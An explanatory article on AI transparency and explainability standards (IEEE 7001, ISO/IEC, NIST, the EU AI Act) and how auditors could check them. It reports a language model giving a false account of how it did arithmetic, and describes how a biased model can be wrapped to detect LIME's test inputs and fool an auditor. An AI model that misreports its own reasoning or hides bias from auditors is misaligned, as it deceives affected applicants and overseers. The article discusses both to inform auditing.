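# Technical standards for AI explainability and transparency

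## What technical standards do and what their key words mean

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for a product, process or organisation, after the experts involved have reached consensus. Familiar standards fix the dimensions of paper or the pressure a water pipe must withstand. Over the past decade, standards bodies have begun to write them for artificial intelligence. A few of these standards cover transparency, which is roughly what people can find out about an AI system, and explainability, which is roughly how well they can understand why it behaves as it does.

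A buyer and a supplier may mean different things by a "transparent" system. Agreeing on a standard gives them a shared list of statements that someone can check. Standards are voluntary unless a contract or law requires them. AI standards vary considerably in how checkable their statements are, and some offer only guidance.

### Who writes the documents, and who can read them

The IEEE, a US-based professional association of engineers, writes standards through working groups. It authorised work on IEEE 7001, *Transparency of Autonomous Systems*, in December 2016, approved the standard five years later and published it in March 2022 (IEEE, 2022). The roboticist Alan Winfield chaired the working group.

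ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) work through national members, so an expert in Japan takes part through the Japanese standards body. The two organisations share a committee for information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee SC 42 handles AI. SC 42 produced ISO/IEC TS 6254, on explainability, published in September 2025, and ISO/IEC 12792, on transparency, published that November.

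CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee, JTC 21, which now drafts standards to support the AI Act, the EU law that places duties on providers of "high-risk" AI systems such as those for hiring or credit scoring. Experts again join through their national bodies. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that Commission officials attend the meetings as observers but do not draft. JTC 21 prefers to build on international texts and writes its own where those do not fit the Act. For example, the Commission found that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, did not match the Act's requirements, and asked for a new standard on quality management. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records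 that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission in November 2026 to make the drafting more transparent.

Anyone can download IEEE 7001 as a free PDF through IEEE's GET program, which gives away selected standards, but ISO sells its documents. In June 2026, ISO's catalogue listed TS 6254 (2025) at 204 Swiss francs and ISO/IEC 12792 (2025) at 181. Free previews usually include the contents list, the scope and some of the definitions, but they often end before the clauses that an auditor would care about most. Public discussion of the ISO texts therefore relies heavily on abstracts, previews and commentary by people who have access to the full documents.

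### Requirements, recommendations and types of document

Technical standards give a few verbs fixed meanings. "Shall" marks a requirement. "Should" marks a recommendation, meaning that one option is particularly suitable or that the drafters prefer it, but a reader who does something else still conforms. "May" gives permission, and "can" states a possibility or a capability. These rules come from the IEEE style manual, which Electric Book Works' *Standard language i.e., shall, should, may, and can* reproduces, and ISO and IEC use the verbs in the same way. The manual bars "must" from mandatory requirements and reserves it for unavoidable situations.

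A supplier with no record of its training data would fail a hypothetical requirement that "the supplier shall document its training data". If the sentence used "should" instead, the same supplier would pass, though the auditor might note the omission. If it used "can", documentation would only be a suggestion, and no supplier could fail for lacking it.

The type of document also indicates its force. According to ISO, an International Standard provides rules, guidelines or characteristics. A Technical Specification covers work that is still developing, or on which members cannot yet agree a full standard. ISO publishes it for immediate use, collects feedback, and may later turn it into an International Standard. A Technical Report only provides information, such as survey data or an account of the state of the art. JTC 21 is preparing one on how its AI Act standards fit together. StandICT.eu's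 *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes this report as containing neither guidance nor requirements.

To certify a company against a document, a certifier needs "shall" statements precise enough to check against evidence. The document's type settles whether certification is possible only for a Technical Report, which contains nothing to certify. A Technical Specification can contain requirements, and *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), which defines the vocabulary of that field, lists technical specifications among the documents that may state them. However, ISO's abstract describes TS 6254 as a description of methods with guidance on when they apply. A full International Standard does not necessarily provide a checklist either. ISO 9001, on quality management, consists of requirements that certifiers have audited for decades, whereas ISO/IEC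 12792 is a taxonomy, an ordered list of kinds of information.

A certificate may cover a product or a management system, which is the set of policies and procedures an organisation uses to run its work. A valid certificate for a developer's AI management system is not evidence that any particular model's explanations are correct.

### From a requirement to a certificate

Conformity assessment is the general term for showing that stated requirements are met. ISO/IEC defines a requirement as any stated need or expectation, whether detailed or general. An auditor needs the requirements fixed in advance because they determine what information to collect.

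Suppose that a bank buys a neural network to score loan applications, and that the standard named in the contract contains this (invented) sentence: "The supplier shall give the buyer a complete list of the inputs that the system uses." Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC’s of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards institute NIST, lay out the steps that would follow:

1. An examiner gathers evidence. In the bank's case this could mean obtaining the list, checking it against the data fields that the software reads, and submitting pairs of test applications that differ only in an unlisted field, to see whether the score moves.
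2. Somebody reviews the evidence and decides whether it demonstrates that the system meets the requirement. The answer can be no.
3. If the answer is yes, an attestation follows: a formal statement of conformity.
4. Repeated checks, which the field calls surveillance, keep the statement valid. They matter more for software that a supplier may update every month than for a length of pipe. If the system stops conforming, the body that issued the statement can suspend or withdraw it.

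An attestation is called a declaration if the supplier itself issues it, and a certification if it comes from a body that is independent of the supplier and has no interest as a user. The bank could also do the checking, as could a consumer group or a regulator acting for users. ISO/IEC count all of these as second parties but have no special word for a second party's attestation. Hiring outsiders does not by itself change the category, so an internal audit remains a first-party activity if the supplier pays a consultant to carry it out and controls the work.

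Certifiers can themselves be accredited, which means that an accreditation body has assessed them and attested that they are competent, impartial and consistent in a specific kind of work. ISO notes that accreditation is not compulsory and that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable. ISO does not certify anyone, so a company's claim to be "certified by ISO" is incorrect.

A certificate is only as good as the requirements behind it. In Carnahan and Phelps's example, the maker of a coffee pot cannot show that it is electrically safe by using a standard that covers the cord but not the heating element, however careful the testing. They also distinguish performance standards from design standards. A performance standard for a water pipe sets the pressure it must withstand and a method for testing that. A design standard prescribes copper of a certain gauge, which rules out steel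 even if steel works better. They prefer performance standards where possible.

The preference for performance requirements is harder to follow for explanations. A performance requirement might be that rejected applicants, after reading the bank's explanation, can correctly predict which change to their application would reverse the decision. A design requirement might be that the bank uses a named explanation method. The design requirement is far easier to audit, but the bank could meet it with explanations that no applicant understands. Testing the performance requirement takes an experiment with people and an agreed pass mark. ISO/IEC's definition of inspection allows professional judgement where a requirement is general, so vaguely worded requirements can still be assessed, but two competent assessors are more likely to disagree about them. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European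 Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) attributes part of the difficulty to AI itself, and lists its random variation in behaviour and its dependence on data among the obstacles to writing good standards.

### What a European citation adds

A harmonised standard is a European standard that CEN, CENELEC or the telecoms body ETSI develops at the European Commission's request to support a particular EU law. The arrangement dates from 1985, when the EU began limiting product legislation to "essential requirements" and leaving technical detail to standards. The Commission has asked for standards to support the AI Act in ten areas, including record keeping, transparency towards users, and human oversight.

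Such a text gains legal effect only after the Commission has reviewed it against the law and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. Publication by the standards body is not enough. Adam Leon Smith explains in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that this step is needed because the standards bodies could in theory adopt texts that are "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong".

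A provider that follows a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning it is treated as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers. An annex to the standard shows which clause covers which requirement. According to the Commission, the presumption shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that thinks the system breaks the law has to prove it. The European Ombudsman's description of such manufacturers as "automatically deemed compliant" is therefore slightly too strong. A provider may also ignore the standard and prove compliance another way, but then the burden of proof is on the provider.

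The first AI Act standard to reach this stage was EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems. According to Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. The standard covers how a provider organises its work, so following it creates no presumption that the provider's systems are transparent in the sense of the Act.

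### Disclosing facts, explaining decisions, finding causes

People use "transparency" and "explainability" for several different activities, and the bank's loan-scoring network shows how far apart these can be.

ISO/IEC use "transparency" mostly to mean disclosure, in which appropriate information about a system reaches the people concerned. For example, the supplier of a system that a bank uses to assess applications might publish the system's purpose, the sources of its training data and its error rate. An auditor can check much of this information against records, but it may not tell an applicant why the bank turned her down.

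For that she needs an explanation of her own case in terms she can follow, such as that her existing debts were too high for her income. Explainability roughly means that a given audience can understand why a system behaves as it does, although the standards bodies define it in several incompatible ways. The audience matters because an explanation that satisfies the bank's statisticians may be useless to the applicant.

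A third activity is to look inside the network and find out what produced the score. Training forms a neural network's decision rules by adjusting its weights, of which a large model has billions, until the outputs are good. Engineers do not write these rules line by line, and nobody can read them directly from the weights. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to work out which internal features and computations produce a trained network's behaviour.

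In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic had a language model complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They found a pattern of activity inside the model that represented Texas, an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin. When they replaced that pattern with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is causal evidence because the swap showed that the model was using the information about Texas, whereas finding the pattern alone would have shown only that the information was present.

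An explanation that a person finds clear can still be false about the system. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches the process that actually produced the output. If the bank's network had responded to the applicant's postcode, the sentence about debts and income would be unfaithful, even if it were plausible and easy to understand. The Anthropic researchers found a real case in the same model. When it added 36 and 59, one internal pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed the last digit. But when the model was asked how it had reached 95, its answer described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. An auditor who had only the question, the correct answer and this explanation would have had little reason to doubt the explanation.

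## IEEE 7001: transparency graded for five groups of people

An assessor using IEEE 7001 grades an autonomous system's transparency from 0 to 5, separately for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. The standard's definition of transparency would exclude the language model's account of carrying the one because it was false, but an assessor following the standard might not notice the falsehood.

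### From an ethical principle to a standard

In 2016 IEEE's standards association launched a global initiative on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems. More than 700 experts contributed to its reports, *Ethically Aligned Design*, according to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. One of the reports' eight general principles is that the basis of a system's decision "should always be discoverable". IEEE formed the 7001 working group in direct response to a recommendation in the same part of the reports.

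*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), a paper about the draft standard, cites a survey of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines. (IEEE puts a P before the number of a standard in preparation.) Transparency appeared in 73 of them, more than any other principle, but Winfield and colleagues complain that each set has its own vague definition. Nobody could audit a product against a principle defined this way, so the working group set out to write levels of transparency that someone could test.

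IEEE 7001 was intended mainly for those who build and run the systems. Disruptive.Asia's *IEEE launches standards project to ensure transparency in autonomous systems* quotes Konstantinos Karachalios, then managing director of IEEE's standards association, who expected the standard to help designers "self-assess and improve transparency early in the development process". An outside assessor can use the same levels, but independent certification was not the main selling point.

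IEEE's *Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2021) defines an autonomous system as one that can make decisions itself in response to some input, with varying degrees of human involvement. This covers care robots, driverless cars, chatbots, medical diagnosis software and the bank's loan-scoring network. The standard explicitly includes systems that use machine learning, along with the data sets used to train them, but excludes the transparency of one machine to another. It defines levels of transparency and the requirements for reaching them, but doesn't advise designers on how to make a system transparent.

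### Honest information about causes

The draft defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behaviour, and presented at a level of abstraction and in a form meaningful to the stakeholder.

A bank explaining a rejection could fail each of these conditions in a different way. If it gave the applicant its network's weights, the information would be honest and about the causes of the decision, but it would mean nothing to her. She could understand the network's overall error rate, but it would not explain why the network turned her down, although it could well count as transparency in the ISO/IEC sense. A plausible sentence about her debts would be dishonest if her postcode had driven the score. Winfield and colleagues stress the honesty condition, under which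 only information that is neither false nor deceptive can comply. A later draft replaces "honest" with "truthful", which does not seem to change much.

The words "or its designers" mean that a user manual or a record of development decisions can count as transparency even if the machine itself displays nothing.

The draft defines explainability as the extent to which a system's internal state and decision-making processes "are accessible to non-expert stakeholders", which makes it the part of transparency that non-experts can use. A debugging tool that only the developers can read would add to a system's transparency but not its explainability. Most researchers in explainable AI do not use the word this way. Winfield and colleagues present their definitions of transparency and explainability as workable for this standard and do not expect everyone to adopt them.

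### The scale for users

The working group chose five levels above zero as a compromise. More levels would have given finer grades, but neighbouring levels would have been hard to tell apart. Level 1 describes measures that a well-designed system already has or could easily add. From level 2 upwards the requirements go beyond normal practice, and the group knew that some depended on continuing research. It decided to push designers further after considering levels on which most good systems of the day would score well. It took account of likely near-term and some medium-term advances, such as explainable AI for machine learning, and ignored remote ones such as machine consciousness.

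Winfield and colleagues abridge the levels for users and give them only for robots. In *Mind The Gap*, Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024) quote the general wording from the August 2021 draft. They found no significant changes relevant to their study between that draft and the published standard.

| Level | Robots, July 2021 paper | All autonomous systems, August 2021 draft |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Little or no transparency |
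| 1 | A user manual on how the robot will behave in different circumstances | Accessible information, with scenarios and general principles of operation |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | Interactive training material |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function that answers in text or speech | A brief, immediate explanation of the latest activity, on request |
| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | A brief, immediate explanation of activity in a given situation, on request |
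| 5 | Not defined | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context |

The clearest change is that the later draft fills in level 5, the top level. Some of the other differences may come only from the abridgement. The October 2021 draft also distinguished several kinds of user, including lay people, experts in the field of application, and technicians who diagnose and maintain the system.

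In the July paper, the user levels are not cumulative, so a designer may offer the interactive simulation of level 2 without the written manual of level 1. A care robot illustrates the purpose of levels 3 and 4. A user who can ask it "what would you do if I fell down?" can start to predict its behaviour before anything goes wrong. She could in principle check the answer against what the robot later does. An answer to "why did you just do that?" is much harder to check, because she cannot see the process it describes.

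### The scale for accident investigators

The levels for investigators borrow from aviation, where flight recorders have helped investigators find out why aircraft crash.

| Level | What an investigator gets from a robot (2021 draft, abridged) |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during the accident, with playback |
| 2 | A log, with dates and times, of sensor inputs, user commands and the outputs to motors and other actuators |
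| 3 | The same log in an existing open or industry format, plus the robot's high-level decisions |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Tools that help to visualise the log |

These levels are cumulative. Level 2 would not have been technically challenging in 2021, though many robots had no such log. Level 3 was harder because no standard log format for robots in general existed yet. (European work on logging comes up later.)

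Level 4 is the biggest step. IEEE points out that investigators of driverless-car accidents often had data from simple event recorders, which showed what went wrong but not why. To record the reasons, the logger needs access to processes inside the control system that the robot's normal software interface does not expose. If a robot chooses among explicit rules, an engineer can make it log the rule that fired. A neural network trained to steer directly from camera images has no such rule to log, and the published description of level 4 does not specify what to log instead.

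### The public, certifiers and lawyers

Winfield and colleagues describe the levels for the other groups in prose and in their worked examples.

For the general public and bystanders, level 1 follows a proposal known as the Turing Red Flag law, which says that people should be unlikely to mistake an autonomous system for anything else and that the system should identify itself at the start of an interaction. This is an older meaning of transparency in robotics, already used by the British research council EPSRC, whose *Principles of Robotics* say that a robot's "machine nature should be transparent". Higher levels add warnings and information about the data the system collects, since it may record passers-by without their consent.

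At the lowest level, certifiers need evidence of how the maker verified the system (checked that it works correctly) and validated it (checked that it is fit for its purpose), including at least a technical specification. In the worked examples, level 2 consists of descriptions of the system and of its validation, and level 3 adds a high-level model or simulation. Higher levels may require the source code and everything a certifier would need to repeat the maker's tests, such as metrics and benchmarks. For a system that learns, this includes what the training data contained and where it came from.

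This part of the scale is the closest to an ordinary audit. Someone with the code, benchmarks and training records can rerun the tests and compare the results. However, a large neural network's decision rules are in its weights, not its source code, so a certifier could repeat every test successfully and still not know why the network behaves as it does.

Lawyers and expert witnesses use the information available to users, certifiers and investigators, along with evidence about the company. In the worked examples, level 1 is a certified quality management system such as ISO 9001, level 2 is an ethical risk assessment that the lawyers and experts can consult, level 3 is a set of processes for ethical governance, and level 4 is a complete audit trail for all of these. The audit trail could matter a great deal in a negligence lawsuit. But a quality certificate has at best a remote connection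 to "the causes of some action", so the levels for this group seem to stretch the standard's definition of transparency.

### How an assessor decides, and what "compliant" means

Each level is a requirement, written as a qualitative property of the system. Winfield and colleagues say the test is whether that property is "demonstrably present". For example, an assessor checks whether the system has a manual that meets the requirement, but does not score the manual's quality.

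This is a sensible way to make transparency auditable, because two assessors are much more likely to agree on whether a robot has a data log than on how understandable the robot is. It works best for features and documents. For a requirement such as "a brief and immediate explanation", the assessor can press the button and see that an explanation appears, but the standard's definition also requires the explanation to be truthful and relevant to the causes. The 2021 paper gives no procedure for checking that. An assessor who checked only that the function exists would pass the language model that described carrying the one. A later section covers what other evidence an assessor could ask for, including findings about a model's internals.

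Under the draft, a system only has to reach level 1 for one of the five groups to comply. The bank's loan-scoring network could therefore comply by having accessible instructions for the bank's staff, even if it had no log for investigators and nobody could tell an applicant why she was rejected.

Winfield and colleagues warn that the statement "system x is compliant with P7001" would be misleading on its own. They want people to report the level for every group, with the evidence. The groups are independent, so a high level for investigators doesn't imply a high level for users. Under the draft, an ethical risk assessment determines how high the levels should be, based on the harm the system could do. Winfield and colleagues recommend the British standard BS 8611 for this assessment. They say level 1 for a single group might be enough for some harmless product with a narrow use. A buyer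 who wants more than that would have to write the levels into the contract.

The standard has two procedures for this. A System Transparency Assessment records the levels that an existing system reaches and the evidence for each. A System Transparency Specification, written before or during a system's design, sets the levels that the system should reach. The paper includes one fictional worked example of each.

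### A talking bear and a hospital cleaner

RoboTED is an imaginary robot teddy bear that connects to the internet over wifi. It recognises speech and chats using cloud software, its eyes are cameras that can recognise faces, and it can shuffle and crawl. An ethical risk assessment found ordinary hazards, such as overheating batteries and people tripping over the bear. It also found that a child might become addicted to the toy or believe that it cares for them, that both children and parents might trust it too much, and that hackers might access images and voice clips. The original design had no data log, so investigating an accident would have been nearly impossible. The transparency assessment assumes that the maker has since added one.

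nextVac is an imaginary company that makes robot vacuum cleaners for homes and wants to sell a new model to hospitals, clinics and care homes. It visits such places, talks to the staff and cleaning contractors, and writes a transparency specification. This feeds into a first product design, which then goes through an ethical risk assessment, and the company repeats the cycle until the design is feasible and deals with the risks.

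| Group | RoboTED: levels reached | nextVac: levels specified |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| General public | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Certifiers | 2 | 3 |
| Accident investigators | 2 | 3 |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | 4 |

The bear's levels for users are based on a manual for parents and an interactive online guide for parents and children. The manual explains the risks of addiction, deception and over-trust and how to reduce them, and shows parents how to guard against hacking and check that personal data has been deleted. For the public, the bear announces that it is a robot whenever it powers up or wakes. For certifiers, it has a certificate under the European safety standard for electric toys, and the maker supplies descriptions of the system and its validation. The bear reaches level 2 for investigators because of its data log, and level 2 for lawyers because the maker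 carried out the ethical risk assessment and can give it to them.

All of this can be checked, and most of it would be useful to a parent. But suppose the bear told a child something frightening. The level 2 log would help an investigator reconstruct what the bear sensed and did, but it would not contain the reasons for the chatbot's reply, because logs only include reasons from level 4. The parents could not ask the bear for its reasons either, because it has no "why did you just do that?" function.

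The cleaner has higher levels than the bear for every group except users, although it is a much simpler machine. The hospital setting partly explains this. nextVac wants physical cues that show people where the sensors are, public information about what data the robot stores and why, a simulation for certifiers, and a log of the robot's high-level decisions. The machine's simplicity also helps, because a robot with a handful of behaviours has few decisions to log. The company's existing quality certificate and ethics procedures supply much of the evidence for lawyers. A buyer who compared only the grades could easily be misled, because they do not rank the two products by how much anyone needs to know about them.

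In the specification, nextVac has to justify the levels it leaves out. It omits the "why" and "what if" functions because the robot will signal its few behaviours with lights and sounds, and it omits logged reasons because the behaviours are few and the robot does not learn. These are decent arguments, but none of them would work for RoboTED, a bear that holds conversations. The outline assessment of RoboTED lists only evidence for the levels it reaches and does not explain why the higher ones are missing. Winfield and colleagues point out the value of these justifications in the specification. An assessment of a finished product would be more informative if it also included them.

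### What the drafters were unsure about

Winfield and colleagues acknowledge several problems that neural networks cause. They ask whether a system is transparent if people can examine every component but still cannot understand how the whole behaves, and they leave the question open. By their definition, the answer should probably be no for most people, because billions of weights are not in a form that is meaningful to them. A specialist with good analysis tools might get something meaningful from the same weights, so the answer could differ between groups and change as the tools improve.

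The working group also argued about whether a plain record, such as a log, is enough or whether people need an explanation that puts it in context. An explanation is easier to use, but a system that generates one is interpreting its own behaviour, which can introduce errors or bias. The draft partly avoids this problem by giving users explanations and investigators logs. The problem returns at level 4 for investigators, where a logged "reason" may itself be the system's interpretation.

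Explanations can also do harm when they work as intended. The paper cites research in which explanation tools made people over-confident in a model. An explanation of the bear's behaviour could reveal private facts about the child who owns it. Openness can also weaken security where secrecy is part of the defence. The working group sometimes found it hard to predict why a group of people would want transparency, which made it hard to decide what to require.

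Some levels called for techniques that designers could not yet readily apply. Winfield and colleagues name the "why" and "what if" functions for users, and the higher levels of verification and validation for systems that learn. They still saw value in assessing learning systems, "even–and especially–if assessment exposes transparency gaps". However, in the standard's wording, as quoted by Schor and colleagues, all the levels "are judged to be technically feasible".

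Since 2021, language models have made it easy to add a function that once looked futuristic for a robot. A chatbot can now answer "why did you just do that?" immediately and in fluent prose, but it is still difficult to get an answer that is reliably true of the process behind the action. The present-or-absent test has therefore become easier to pass without the user learning any more about the system.

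### Reviews and uses

*AI Watch* (Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues, 2023), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is the most detailed public review. It compared the October 2021 draft with the Commission's proposed AI Act. Two experts reviewed each document independently, then agreed on scores between 0 and 1 that roughly combine how much of a legal requirement the document covers and in what depth. The draft scored 0.75 for record keeping, 0.38 for human oversight and 0.22 for transparency.

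The IEEE draft scored low for transparency because it concentrated on explaining behaviour, while the Act's article on transparency lists specific items that instructions for use must contain. On human oversight, the draft had a lot on understanding a system but little on controlling it or intervening. The reviewers thought its explanation levels went beyond what the Act required. They advised European drafters to reuse parts of the text, especially on logging.

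Their criticisms of the wording matter more for an auditor. Terms such as "detailed", "appropriate" and "accessible" need sharper definitions if different assessors are to reach the same result. The reviewers also found it unclear how to assess the highest levels systematically, such as those requiring explanations in natural language, and the draft seemed to them to rely on suitable techniques already existing. Its annex gives example scenarios, including a credit scoring system and a medical decision aid, but the reviewers wanted more technical detail about the systems and the measures taken. These are fair objections to a text meant to be "measurable, testable", and they suggest that the present-or-absent test is less objective than it sounds.

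Between September and December 2021, Schor and colleagues ran an online questionnaire for designers and then interviewed designers about definitions, scenarios and recommendations from the August draft of IEEE 7001. The participants considered transparency important and difficult to implement, and they welcomed help. But many did not find the standard's recommendations for users particularly appropriate. The researchers say they did not intend the study as an assessment of the standard itself, and designers may misjudge what users need. Designers' views still matter because a voluntary standard depends on designers choosing to follow it.

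Researchers have drawn design ideas from the published standard. In *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots*, Heinisch, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2024) recorded the physiological and emotional reactions of 146 people who asked a robot for advice in a mock hardware store. For the 21 people in the "transparency" condition, the team put up explanatory signs that followed IEEE 7001. A hidden operator selected the robot's lines throughout, so the data can show how customers react to the signs, but not whether the signs reveal how an autonomous system decides.

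Other work refers to the standard more briefly. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) draws on it for the transparency part of a wider account of trustworthiness. *Principle 2 Appropriate Transparency and Explainability*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists it beside TS 6254 and ISO/IEC 12792 as a standard to consider under the UK's AI principles. IEEE presents it as a complement to its certification programme, CertifAIEd. Published gradings of products on sale would show whether independent assessors agree on the levels, but none of these sources provides one.

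Winfield and colleagues hoped for a family of more precise standards, numbered 7001.1, 7001.2 and so on, for fields such as driverless vehicles and healthcare. In December 2025, IEEE's record still showed the 2021 edition as active and listed no current projects for the working group, either to revise it or to write a version for one sector. IEEE retires standards that go ten years without a revision, which for 7001 would mean the end of 2031.

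IEEE is also developing a newer grading standard, P8000.1, titled *Standard for a Method to Assess the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence*. It is to grade AI systems on several principles, including transparency, accountability, privacy and fairness. It will define indicators for each principle and address how the principles depend on one another. IEEE approved the project in September 2025, and its working group approved a first draft in April 2026.

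## Rival definitions of explainability, 2020 to 2024

Winfield and colleagues did not expect everyone to adopt the definitions they wrote for IEEE 7001, and other drafters chose different ones. Between 2020 and 2023, ISO/IEC and NIST published five documents that deal with explainability. One does not define the word, and the other four define it so differently that the same explanation can pass under one document and fail under another.

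### Three ISO/IEC documents

ISO/IEC's *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (TR 24028, 2020) is a Technical Report, so it contains no requirements. It lists transparency and explainability among the ways to establish trust in an AI system. Its clause on explainability covers the aims of explanations, the difference between explaining beforehand and afterwards, levels of explainability, and how to evaluate explanations. But its glossary doesn't define explainability, interpretability or transparency, though it defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". If a contract asked for a system "explainable in the sense of TR 24028", an auditor would have no definition to apply. In June 2026, ISO/IEC still listed this first edition as published.

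ISO/IEC's *Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems* (2020), or TR 29119-11, comes from a different subcommittee, which works on software engineering, and is mainly for testers who are new to AI. It defines explainability as the "level of understanding how the AI-based system came up with a given result", and interpretability as the "level of understanding how the underlying (AI) technology works". For the bank's loan-scoring network, explainability would concern one applicant's rejection, and interpretability would concern how such a network turns inputs into scores.

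Both definitions describe a level of understanding, but they don't specify how much is enough or whose understanding counts, so an auditor would not know whether to question the bank's statisticians or the applicant. The report remains in force, and ISO/IEC closed a periodic review of it in March 2026.

*Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022) is a free International Standard that other AI standards can build on. It defines explainability as a property of an AI system, namely that it expresses the important factors influencing its results in a way humans can understand. A note adds that the aim is to answer "why?" without arguing that the result was the best one.

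Under ISO/IEC 22989, explainability depends on the system's output rather than a person's understanding. Suppose the loan network gives only a score, and an engineer works out how it reached one. Her work raises the network's explainability under TR 29119-11, but the network still has none under ISO/IEC 22989 because its output includes nothing about the factors behind the score.

Debate over the definitions continued after the vocabulary standard. In January 2023 the AI Standards Hub, a British initiative, held a workshop on the early drafts of ISO/IEC 12792 and TS 6254. The participants spent most of their time on how to define transparency and explainability, and produced a revised set of definitions. In 2025 ISO/IEC published another definition of explainability in TS 6254.

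### NIST's four principles

NIST specialises in measurement, and it treated explainability as something that people should eventually be able to measure. After a public workshop and a comment period, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that an explainable system should follow four principles:

- Explanation: the system delivers or contains evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
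- Meaningful: the intended recipients can understand the explanations.
- Explanation accuracy: an explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output, or the system's process.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions its designers intended, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The report, IR 8312, proposes principles but sets no requirements for certification. The principles apply only to systems that are intended or required to be explainable. It defines explanation broadly, since it counts documentation and information about the data used to develop a system as part of that system's "process".

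The explanation principle sets no standard of quality. A bank that told every rejected applicant "your score was too low" would satisfy it.

Whether an explanation is meaningful depends on who receives it and what they need it for, and can change as they gain experience with the system. Researchers test whether an explanation is meaningful by asking people to predict a system's output for a given input, or how the output would change if the input did. In one experiment that Phillips and colleagues describe, people predicted a model's outputs more accurately when they saw less of its workings, perhaps because the extra information overloaded them.

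### Explanation accuracy

The language model's account of carrying the one was false, but it followed both of these principles. It violated the principle of explanation accuracy, which is close to faithfulness.

Explanation accuracy is separate from decision accuracy, which is whether the system's judgement is right. The bank's network might correctly reject an applicant who would have defaulted, but the bank might give her a false reason. The bank could also accurately explain how the network came to reject a reliable borrower by mistake.

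An accurate explanation need not be complete. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a weather alert that reads "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" It omits the forecasters' reasons for issuing the warning, but is short enough for a wide audience to understand and act on quickly. An engineer debugging a system may need every internal step. Because more detail can make an explanation more accurate but less useful to a lay reader, Phillips and colleagues allow for flexible measures of accuracy.

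That flexibility is reasonable, but it makes an auditor's job harder. The bank's letter is simplified if it leaves out a factor that barely moved the score, but misleading if it leaves out the main factor. The report does not define the boundary between simplifying and misleading, so a contract would have to.

Researchers had several ways to measure explanation accuracy by 2021, although none was an agreed standard:

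- They build a simple stand-in for the model and check how often its predictions match the model's own.
- They delete the inputs that the explanation marks as important, such as certain pixels in a photo, and see how much the output changes.
- They compare the explanations of differently trained networks. If the networks differ a lot and the explanations hardly do, the explanations probably reveal little about either network.

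An explanation that matches a model's predictions can still be wrong about how the model reached them, because two models can give the same answers for different reasons. A supplier can also exploit the way an explanation tool works to hide bias. LIME, a popular tool, explains a single decision by submitting many slightly altered versions of the input and fitting a simple model to the answers. Researchers have shown that a developer can wrap a biased model in code that detects these artificial inputs and applies a harmless rule to them. Real applicants would still get the biased decisions, but LIME's explanation would show the harmless rule, so an auditor who relied on LIME alone would pass the system.

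Phillips and colleagues also assessed people's explanations of their own decisions against the four principles and found the explanations largely unreliable. In experiments on "choice blindness", participants gave reasons for choices they had never made. A human loan officer might therefore fail the accuracy principle too. This matters when setting a pass mark for machines, but it does not seem a good reason to drop the principle, because an auditor can rerun a network, but not a loan officer, thousands of times with altered inputs.

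### Knowledge limits

The report illustrates knowledge limits with a system that identifies bird species. If a user submits a picture of an apple, the system should indicate that it found no bird. If the picture shows a bird but is too blurry, the system should indicate that instead of guessing the species. For the bank, a comparable case would be an applicant with a form of income absent from the training data.

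Unlike the other principles, this one mainly governs when a system should answer. None of the ISO/IEC definitions above includes anything like it. A loan network could give true, clear reasons for every decision and still violate the principle by scoring people it had no basis for scoring.

An auditor could test for this by submitting inputs from outside the system's domain and counting how often it declines to answer. The second condition, sufficient confidence, is harder to check. The system compares its confidence with an internal threshold, so a network that assigns high confidence to wrong answers about unfamiliar applicants will answer anyway. Phillips and colleagues knew of little work on evaluating knowledge limits and left the topic out of their review of methods.

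### "What happened", "how" and "why"

In 2023 NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* distinguishes three terms. Transparency covers what happened in a system, explainability covers how the system made a decision, and interpretability covers why it made that decision and what the decision means to the user.

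Transparency is the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it. This information can show "what happened", and it ranges from design decisions and training data to who decided to deploy the system. The bank's records might show that version 3 of the network gave the applicant a score of 580 and that the bank's cut-off was 600.

NIST defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation", which can show "how" the system made the decision. For the bank, this would be an account of how the network combines its inputs into a score.

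Interpretability can show why a system produced an output and what that output means given the system's purpose. For example, a loan applicant's score might mean that her debts make repayment unlikely.

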